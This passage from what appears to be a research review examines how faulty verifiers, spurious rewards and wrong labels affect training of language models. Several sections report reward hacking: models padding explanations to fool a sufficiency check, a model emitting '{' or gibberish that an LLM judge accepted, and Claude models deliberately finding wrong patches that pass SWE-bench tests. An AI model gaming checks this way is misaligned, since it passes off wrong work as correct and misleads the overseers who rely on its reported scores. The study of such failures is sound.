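The full score also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

One simplified verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features matter and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. This verifier gives full marks, but precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the true score is 0.55.

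Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each verifier, starting from a true score of 0.73. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Final true score |
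|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the allow or block decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.31 | 0.64 |

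With the second and third verifiers in the table, the model learned to cite more features. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the verifier's average score was 0.94 at the end of training, but the true score had fallen to 0.67. The decision-only verifier failed because nearly every response already stated the right decision, so the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

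Misreading features at random did about as much damage as the exploitable verifiers. This is consistent with the earlier results on random flips, because a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. The misread features made the verifier's scores lower than the true ones, so a developer would at least have seen poor results, whereas the scores from the exploitable verifiers looked excellent.

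Some inaccurate verifiers did little harm. One was missing an access rule and greatly underestimated the true score, but it usually ranked explanations in the right order, which matters more in GRPO-style training than the absolute scores. The models trained with it finished at 0.88 and 0.84. A language model judge also produced a good result, 0.87, in a single run.

Selection error predicted the type of outcome better than it predicted the size of the effect. In the original runs, damage was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of steps with unequal rewards. At the same value of that product, verifiers that overestimated quality did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underestimated it. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, the sufficiency check still did harm in all ten runs, but it lowered the true score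 by only 0.02 to 0.10 relative to exact rewards, compared with 0.22 originally. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

The advance check also depends on its examples. It could detect the sufficiency check's weakness because the test set included explanations padded with irrelevant features. A developer who hadn't thought of padding might have missed the problem. Even a measure that penalises padding can fail to reveal it on other tasks. When the models explained decisions from real access policies, the padding model had the highest $F_1$ score because citing almost every feature happened to work well there.

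### From planted errors to maths verifiers in use

Experiments with planted errors can show that a type of fault can ruin training, but not how often real verifiers contain such faults or how soon a model would find them. A planted keyword always fools the verifier and is the only fault present, whereas a real verifier may have many weak faults that interact. Results from small models also may not hold for larger ones. A more capable model might discover an exploit that a small model never tries, but it might also solve the task often enough that an exploit would add less reward.

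Existing rule-based maths verifiers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and Huang and colleagues found that this happens more often when the model is stronger or the questions are harder. On one difficult dataset, the rules accepted only 78% of correct answers.

Huang and colleagues tried to fix this with a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks answers that the rules reject. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B, its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules alone, and to 57.3 with a hybrid that used a general-purpose model of 1.5 billion parameters. The gap didn't close with more training. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid's advantage was 3.6 points.

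They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. Among answers the rules had rejected, the share of correct ones it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But training with this improved judge gave a best score of only 55.6. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards jumped while rewards from GPT-4o, used as a more reliable grader, fell sharply. The trained model had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted.

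Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges directly with such tricks. The general-purpose model accepted 24% of answers consisting of empty symbols, although the earlier training run had never exploited this weakness. The researchers suggest that the model being trained wasn't strong enough to find it. A successful run with a small model therefore doesn't show that a verifier is safe for a stronger one.

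How often a judge accepted trick answers also depended on its type. The judges above write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and a misleading response can influence that reasoning. The judge xVerify-3B gives only a verdict, and it accepted about 1% or less of the trick answers in the main categories. In a training run, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of the average GPT-4o gave.

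Training against a faulty judge can also give different results from run to run, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

The choice of verifier matters more when answers are hard to compare. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets with three verifiers. The first dataset mostly has numerical answers, while the second asks for objects such as matrices and equations. The table gives the average score on maths and science benchmarks, where the model scored 13.3 before this training.

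| Verifier | Mostly numerical answers | Complex mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (math-verify) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small fine-tuned judge (general-verifier) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Large general-purpose judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On the second dataset, training with the small judge made the model worse, even though the judge had agreed with human graders 83% of the time in a separate test. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even slight errors in a verifier can badly damage training. But the 83% figure doesn't measure the judge's ordinary error rate, because the test consisted of 168 cases on which two other verifiers had disagreed. The fall below the starting score looks more like the model exploiting the judge than the effect of random errors. The large judge may also have had an advantage, because it had written the dataset's reference answers.

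### Recovering correct answers

Replacing the rules with a judge risks introducing exploitable false positives, but the rules reject some correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 maths responses that a widely used rule-based verifier had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. (The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as a share of all responses.) The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

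These rejections removed much of the training signal on difficult questions. Early in training, the verifier marked every response wrong for about 50% of the questions, compared with 35% under more accurate labels. For the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the model had produced at least one correct response but learned nothing from it.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to review only the responses that the rules reject. Using TinyV added about 6% to the resources needed for training. On a benchmark of answers that are hard to verify, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7% after training with TinyV, compared with 58.6% after training with the rules alone. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for a version specialised in maths. The true gains may be larger, because Xu and colleagues graded these three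 benchmarks with the same rules, which can reject correct answers.

False negatives did more lasting harm here than in the arithmetic experiments, probably because the model couldn't avoid them. In the arithmetic task, it could switch to another format or language and still earn a reward for a correct answer. If the reference answer is a phrase and the rules accept no other wording, the model has to guess the exact phrase.

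## Training on wrong answers: what a model can still learn

Researchers have also trained models on data that was supposed to contain no correct verdicts or solutions, and some of these models still improved. Much of the improvement came from abilities the models already had, and some came from correct material that remained in the data. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning need separate treatment because a wrong label in reinforcement learning only affects the reward, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a wrong solution word for word.

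### Rewards that ignore or contradict the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised model, with each of several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows the gain from each reward after 300 steps.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
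| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the response | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

To get the wrong answers, they took the model's most common answer to each training question and kept only the questions where that answer didn't match the reference. Qwen's standard prompt asks for the boxed format.

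These gains mostly disappeared in other model families. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the wrong-answer or format reward, but OLMo models improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer. Llama models often stayed flat or got worse with the weaker rewards. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al.) therefore recommends testing any new reward on several model families, with a meaningless reward as a control.

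### Abilities the model already had

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Writing code this way ruined accuracy in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, but on MATH-500 the model was right in 60.9% of its responses with code and 35.0% of those without. Training with any of the weaker rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more.

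Shao and colleagues then tested whether the code caused the improvement. When they made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points. When they gave the format reward only to responses without Python, the gain disappeared. But under the same restriction, a model rewarded for wrong answers still improved as much as before on MATH-500, and somewhat less on harder tests, so code is only part of the explanation.

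The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B instead improved mostly by switching from code to ordinary language. It wrote code in 92.2% of its responses but was right less often with code (39.9%) than without (61.5%). On average, 93.9% of its improvement came from questions where it made this switch. In both models, training mostly changed which of two existing methods the model used.

Even the starting score depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to maths raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the standard prompt. If this means percentage points, as in the team's earlier paper, the increase is nearly as large as the gain from 300 steps of coin-flip rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers, including the earlier one, on related grounds. They compare the reported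 starting scores with official or standardised results, and argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

Another possibility is that the model had seen the benchmark questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards activate memorised answers in Qwen models. However, the second study counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model solved by switching to code would also count.

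The evidence on recall is mixed. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark questions changed, which a memorised answer can't explain. But its gains were much smaller on new questions. On AIME 2024, a competition maths test, wrong-answer and coin-flip rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, which the model can't have seen in pre-training, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers clearly worked better. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so part of this difference could be chance.

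### How a coin flip can change a model

Coin-flip rewards shouldn't push a model in any direction on average, because every response has the same chance of a reward. The push comes from clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model. For each token, let $\rho$ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

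where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, clipping cancels any update that would raise the token's probability further, but allows updates that would lower it. Once $\rho$ is below 0.8, clipping cancels updates that would lower it further and allows those that would raise it.

With random rewards, updates that raise a token's probability and updates that lower it are equally common before clipping. Once the probability has moved too far from its old value, clipping removes the updates that would move it further, so the remaining ones push it back. A token that started at 0.9 can never exceed $\rho = 1/0.9 = 1.11$, which is too small to trigger clipping, so it can get the extra upward push but never the extra downward one. A token that started at 0.1 can get both. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely become more likely, and so do the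 habits they belong to, such as writing code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. None of the runs showed a robust improvement in about 650 steps, and performance in repeat runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found that clipping under meaningless rewards makes a model's output less varied. They add that reducing variety alone isn't enough to improve accuracy, so the habits that become more common also have to be good ones.

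Clipping explains the coin-flip result better than it explains the other results. A reward for wrong answers or for boxed answers favours some responses over others, so it can change a model without clipping. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their first version. In the February 2026 revision, they make clipping the main explanation and say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

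### When the wrong labels really are wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined a random sample of 20 answers from the wrong-answer dataset and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the verifier failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

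Zhu and Kang then checked the whole dataset for correct answers mislabeled as wrong. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each question, a rule-based verifier compared these with the supposedly wrong answer, and GPT-5 rechecked for matches that differed only in wording or notation. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the examples, which left 12,769 questions. A final manual check of 100 examples found no correct answers, so probably fewer than 3% of the remaining examples contain one.

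They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again, this time on the cleaned dataset. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition test. Compared with a model rewarded for any boxed answer, it scored about the same or up to 5.6 points lower. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap on MATH-500 between training on wrong answers and training on correct ones was only 5.0 points. The two studies used different settings, but the correct answers hidden in the original dataset probably account for part of the difference.

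The two studies agree on more than Zhu and Kang suggest when they call the earlier findings invalid. Shao and colleagues had proposed that a wrong answer might act like a format reward, because the model has to finish its response and present an answer the verifier can read. They also suggested that a near miss may follow mostly correct reasoning. Zhu and Kang's results fit the first idea well. They weaken the claim that wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones, but they don't contradict the coin-flip result, which involves no answers.

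Zhu and Kang also tested random labels, but they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the stored answers. Training on these left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score, even though they stopped training early. Rewarding responses by coin flip can also be called "random rewards", but it is a very different kind of training. With a random number as the stored answer, the correct response almost never earns a reward, and only a response that happens to give that number does.

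Even where wrong labels improved the model's first attempt, they narrowed the range of questions it could solve. Averaged over the benchmarks, the model trained on wrong answers beat the untrained one when each had one attempt per question. With more attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one. It also received 149% more reward during training than the model trained on correct answers, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give.

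The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The smallest losses are weak evidence for this, because they are within the chance variation that Plesner and colleagues measured on Python problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found little loss in most settings with up to 30% wrong labels.

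Zhu and Kang trained models on data with 50% wrong labels, comparing plain GRPO with five methods that might cope better with noise, including DAPO and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues. None beat GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. The forward correction was given the true noise rate, but it assumes random errors, which wrong stored answers don't produce.

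### Natural errors in database questions

A model's wrong answers may not resemble the mistakes in ordinary datasets, so Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. In Text2SQL tasks, a model turns a question in everyday language into a database query. The verifier runs the query and accepts it if it returns the same result as the reference query. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One author proposed each correction and another checked it.

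Zhu and Kang then trained five models, ranging from 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected examples. The models trained on the originals were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. Because the test questions also came from BIRD, an uncorrected test could have favoured models that had learned the dataset's mistakes. They therefore used a version in which another organisation had corrected 161 of the 498 questions. The forward correction didn't reliably help here either, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples.

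This comparison is the most direct evidence that correct labels matter in reinforcement learning, because the examples were otherwise the same, the errors were natural and all five models lost accuracy. It covers one type of task and a small training set, which the models went through ten times, giving them many chances to learn each wrong query.

### Why a wrong majority vote still gives mostly right rewards

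A developer without reference answers can use the model's own majority vote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times, took the most common answer as the label, and rewarded responses that matched it. It recomputed the labels as the model changed. On AIME 2024, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%, although only 37% of the labels were right at the start.

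Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit". A wrong response gets the right reward, 0, as long as it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. Weak models' wrong answers vary widely, so most of these answers differ from the label. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were right. *TR-ICRL* (2026) found the same pattern with a method that gives the model its rewards as messages in the prompt. On AIME 2024, about 17% of its labels but 72% of its rewards were right.

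Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and a model gives ten responses. Two give 15, one gives 12, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, so the majority label is 15.

| Answer | Responses | Reward | Is the reward right? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the label, but wrong) | 2 | 1 | No | +2.0 |
| 12 (correct) | 1 | 0 | No | −0.5 |
| Seven other wrong answers | 7 | 0 | Yes | −0.5 |

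Seven of the ten rewards are right, but the verifier rejects the only correct answer and accepts two of the nine wrong ones. Its true-positive rate is 0 and its false-positive rate is 2/9, so Youden's J is −0.22. Training makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely.

The same thing happens whenever the majority is wrong, at least in the simple model where each answer has its own logit. Let $P_C$ be the probability of the correct answer, $P_W$ that of the wrong majority answer, and $P_k$ that of answer $k$. Following the gradient of the reward gives

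$$\frac{dP_C}{dt} = P_C P_W\left(\sum_{k \ne W} P_k^2 \;-\; P_W(1-P_W) \;-\; P_C\right)$$

No answer is more common than the majority answer, so the sum can't exceed $P_W(1-P_W)$. The bracketed term is therefore always negative, and the correct answer becomes less likely no matter how many of the rewards are right.

A high share of correct rewards is also easy to get when a model is usually wrong. If the model answers 12.9% of questions correctly, a verifier that rejected every response would be right 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it. The 92% that Zuo and colleagues measured is only slightly higher.

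### What majority voting teaches

If a wrong majority can't teach the correct answer to its own question, the improvement must come from elsewhere. Training on questions with a correct majority makes the model's answers more consistent, and what it learns there can also help with other questions. Zuo and colleagues saw evidence of this on AMC, where a smaller Qwen model's final average accuracy was more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy, so some of the original wrong majorities must have changed.

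Part of that transfer may involve little mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. On the easiest level, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the original responses probably rambled or never reached an answer. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the model knows too little about the task.

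*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked how three models did on individual questions during this kind of training. Averaged over two benchmarks, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the questions before training. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before, and their accuracy fell on 21.6%. Overall scores rose because the models became more consistent on questions they could already solve.

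Weaker models lost more. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of questions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but on 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the questions reliably. Lin and colleagues describe these questions as going from correct to incorrect, but many of the drops must have been partial, because the Llama model still scored 52.1% overall. If it had failed on 53.8% of the questions, it could have scored at most 46.2%.

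On questions that Llama ended up losing or never solved, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains a larger share of the next vote.

Lin and colleagues try to interrupt the cycle by tracking how often the majority answer changes. While it is still changing, they reduce the rewards and give small rewards to other common answers. Once the majority answer to a contested question stops changing, they skip many of the updates for that question. With this method, Llama's accuracy fell on 28.0% of questions, down from 60.2%. The method protects correct answers that could still become the majority, but it can't check whether the final majority answer is right. Tool verification can sometimes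 correct a wrong majority vote because it adds evidence from outside the model.

### Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers

A wrong final answer is a small part of what a model learns from in fine-tuning. A typical example contains a question and a long written solution, and the model trains on every token of the solution. Most of those tokens may be correct even if the final answer is wrong.

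In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct maths solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long reasoning and often backtracks or checks its work. They repeated the training with solutions with wrong final answers, and again with damaged copies of the correct solutions. The table shows the average score on four maths benchmarks.

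| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct solutions, 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| Correct solutions, 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| Correct solutions, all digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Correct solutions, all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct solutions, all reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |

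The wrong solutions produced two-thirds as much improvement as the correct ones. The 3.2-point gap is imprecise because more than three-quarters of it comes from AIME 2024, where the score was 40% with correct solutions and 30% with wrong ones, a difference of three questions. The wrong solutions may also have come from harder questions, since QwQ had failed on them.

### Separating structure from content

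The damaged copies give a cleaner comparison because the questions stay the same. Replacing 70% of the digits made many calculations meaningless but kept the order of the argument, and it lowered the score by 4.3 points. Shuffling all the reasoning steps lowered it by 10.2 points, which was the whole improvement, even though the content of each step was unchanged. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the content of individual steps. They also removed every sentence containing words such as "wait" or "but", which lowered the score by only 3.3 points, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on those sentences.

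Their conclusion that content matters less than structure holds only while enough of the content remains intact. With all the digits replaced, the model could hardly answer anything. Shuffling every step and changing 70% of the digits also aren't equal amounts of damage. When they shuffled only a third of the steps, the average score was 62.3, about the same as with 70% of the digits replaced.

A correct solution isn't always good training data. In the version with deleted steps, Li and colleagues removed only the exploratory reasoning and kept the final write-up, which included a correct step-by-step explanation. The model ended up 7.2 points worse than before training. They suggest that the model needs examples of recovering from errors and dead ends.

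### Testing whether partly correct steps help

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a solution can be wrong before it stops being useful. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model, on three sets of solutions to the same collection of maths problems. People wrote one set, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the other two, one with correct answers and one with wrong answers. They also asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false intermediate results, and mixed these with its correct ones. The table shows the best accuracy each version reached on MATH-500.

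| Training data | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% |
| Model solutions, correct answers | 23% |
| Model solutions, wrong answers | 19% |
| Correct model solutions with 25% completely flawed | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |

The same model wrote the wrong-answer set and the completely flawed set, and every solution in both led to a wrong answer. Training on the first gave a score of 19% and training on the second gave 8%, which is good evidence that partly correct steps help. Format alone can't explain the improvement, because the flawed solutions looked like ordinary model solutions but left the model below its untrained score of 12%. However, deliberately invented formulas could teach bad habits that natural mistakes don't.

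Fine-tuning on wrong-answer solutions has only a small benefit over no fine-tuning. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% without fine-tuning when the prompt included four worked examples. Fine-tuning on wrong-answer solutions raised that score by 2 points, while fine-tuning on human solutions didn't raise it. Chandra and colleagues also report the highest test score reached during training, so every result looks somewhat better than a developer could expect.

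Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with wrong final answers from each of two models, and found only minor problems in six from one model and seven from the other. They also found fundamental errors in four of ten solutions with correct final answers from the Gemma model. One question asked how many ways a student could choose four courses, including English and at least one of two maths courses. The solution counted some selections more than once and left out others, but still reached the correct total of 9. A verifier that checks only the final answer keeps this solution and rejects one whose reasoning is correct except for a slip in the last line.

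*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows that this gap can grow with difficulty. The study trained a model only on valid reasoning. On problems like those in training, the model's answers and reasoning were usually correct together, but on problems that needed more steps, correct answers more often came with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid reasoning passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only a check of how the quantities in the problem depended on one another.

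The type of mistake also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, which found that models tolerate many isolated errors, such as a single miscalculation, but that even a few logical errors do harm if they corrupt all the later steps. This could explain why so many random digits did little harm to Li and colleagues' model, since the rest of each written argument was the same as if the calculations had been right.

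### Testing the effect of familiar wording

Chandra and colleagues found that a small model learned less from correct human solutions than from a larger model's wrong ones. They attribute this to model-written text being closer to what the small model would write itself, and so easier for it to learn from. To test this, they had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the content. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter version. The 9-billion-parameter version then beat the versions trained on the larger model's own solutions.

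This comparison isolates the effect of wording fairly well because the problems and mathematics stay the same. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the base model, which suggests that familiarity isn't the only benefit. A paraphrase can also spell out a step that a human author left implicit, even if the prompt forbids adding details.

### Hard problems can make wrong solutions look better

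One of the strongest results in favour of training on wrong answers comes from programming. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had written for competition problems. They ran the solutions against up to 50 generated tests per problem, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections of them and tested it on two programming benchmarks.

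| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Programs that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Programs that failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

Models trained on failed programs scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than models trained on successful ones, but on CodeContests the difference was only 0.2 points. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed programs came from harder problems, because DeepSeek-R1 usually solved the easy ones. The two training sets therefore differed in difficulty as well as correctness. Training on the unfiltered set gave the best scores, but that set was also almost three times as large.

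*Shape of Thought* suggests that difficulty is an important part of the explanation. When Chandra and colleagues took correct and wrong solutions from largely the same problems, training on the correct ones worked better, by 4 points for Gemma-2-2B on MATH-500 and by 2 to 6 points for three models on the MBPP programming problems. On GSM8K, training on wrong solutions worked better by 1 or 2 points, but the two sets covered different problems. The wrong solutions came from the only 594 GSM8K problems that the larger Gemma model had answered incorrectly, which were probably harder than average. The correct solutions were a random sample.

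Neither study held correctness fixed and varied only the difficulty, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect of variety is equally hard to isolate. Ahmad and colleagues saw the largest gains when they added new, varied and difficult questions to their dataset, but each expansion also added more examples. The main lesson for developers from their comparison is that a filter can remove hard questions along with wrong answers. Generating more attempts at those questions could keep them in the dataset without the errors, provided the model sometimes solves them.

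### Testing how much depends on prior ability

Li and colleagues' other results suggest that long reasoning relies heavily on what a model already knows. Training on 16,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average score from 54.2 to 69.4. Updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters worked about as well as updating all of them, which would be surprising if the model had to acquire much new knowledge.

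If so, wrong solutions should be less useful when the model starts with little ability. Chandra and colleagues tested three models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Before training, the models solved none of the puzzles without examples in the prompt. After training on wrong solutions they solved 16% to 21%, and after training on correct ones they solved 34% to 38%. The wrong solutions all followed the rules of the puzzle and only missed the target, so the models could still learn from them what a legal answer looks like. Finding the right combination depended much more on training on correct solutions.

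## Real training sets: how often tests accept wrong work, and what that does

Researchers selected the wrong answers used in those experiments. In ordinary training sets, wrong work gets in because the verifier accepts it, so researchers need a separate check to find it. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where a researcher can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

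### Comparing accepted patches with the reference fix

In a typical software-engineering task, a model receives a code repository with a bug and a description of the problem, called the issue. The model's edits form a patch, and the verifier runs tests on the patched program. The reference answer is a patch that fixes the bug. Dataset builders usually confirm that the tests fail on the buggy program and pass with the reference patch, but this doesn't show whether the tests would accept a wrong patch.

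Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong patches among solutions that had passed their tests and become training data. Rajan first compared each patch's text with the reference fix, then had a language model write a script that ran the changed code on a handful of inputs and marked which ones the issue described. The script ran on both the patched program and the reference version. If the results differed on an input the issue described, a model judged whether the patch was wrong or only different.

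The final judgment matters because many differences are harmless, such as a change in the order of a list. Of 873 accepted patches from SWE-smith, 61% behaved differently from the reference fix on some input and 19.4% did so on an input from the issue, but the reviewing model labeled only 6.9% as wrong. The table compares SWE-smith with two other sets.

| Training data | Source of the tasks | Patches tested | Judged wrong |
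|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Bugs inserted into working code | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | Past changes to real projects | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | Past changes to real projects | 384 | 2.3% |

These figures reflect the verifier's precision, not its false-positive rate. They are also uncertain, because no person labelled any of the cases. On SWE-smith, two model reviews both marked 6.4% of the patches as wrong, and at least one marked 10.5% as wrong. The ranking of the three sets is also unreliable, because the Open-SWE-Traces patches came from 229 repositories and went through a stricter review, while the other samples covered 12 and 5 repositories. A script with few inputs can also miss errors.

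Some of the wrong patches fixed only part of the problem, some removed a check the program needed, and a few worked only for the inputs in the tests. In two of the nine wrong Open-SWE-Traces cases, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same software update, so a patch could pass without addressing the issue. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases judged harmless, the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

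### Why the measured rate depends on who searches

The rates above count wrong patches from models that were given a bug to fix. A model that deliberately looks for wrong patches that pass the tests finds them for many more tasks. Rajan tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and called a task hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, and found a patch for 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one run.

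Both models faced the same tests, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on what the attacker knows. The prompt included an excerpt of the reference fix, and Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0% without it. The rate also depends on how hackability is defined, because a patch that differs from the reference may still be a valid fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes gives rates of 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt.

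A patch that passes the tests may be correct even if its author meant it to be wrong. When Rajan withheld the reference fix, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches were copies of it. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the real fix, although the model may also have memorised some of these fixes. The first version of the study didn't compare patches with the reference fix, and it reported a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4 instead of 22.4%.

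Tests can still accept wrong work after extensive repairs. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours on the benchmark and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that the tests accepted for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. It had two attempts per task, one before seeing the tests and one after.

### Why new tests often reject the reference fix

A developer might ask a model to write extra tests that reject the wrong patches. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of 105 such tests (61.9%) also rejected the reference fix, so they replaced false positives with false negatives.

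To find out why, Rajan examined six failing tests from an earlier run, all of which a model judge had approved. Each contained an ordinary programming mistake, such as importing a module incorrectly or expecting the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. Two of the six also could not have worked, because the patch they were meant to reject was a copy of the reference fix. A test writer has to predict exactly what a correct program will do, and here the model proposed each test before anyone had run it.

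Running every new test on the reference fix catches these mistakes, but some tests also pass on the wrong patch, so they don't block it. The model judge often missed such tests. In the run without a reference check, it rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only 1.

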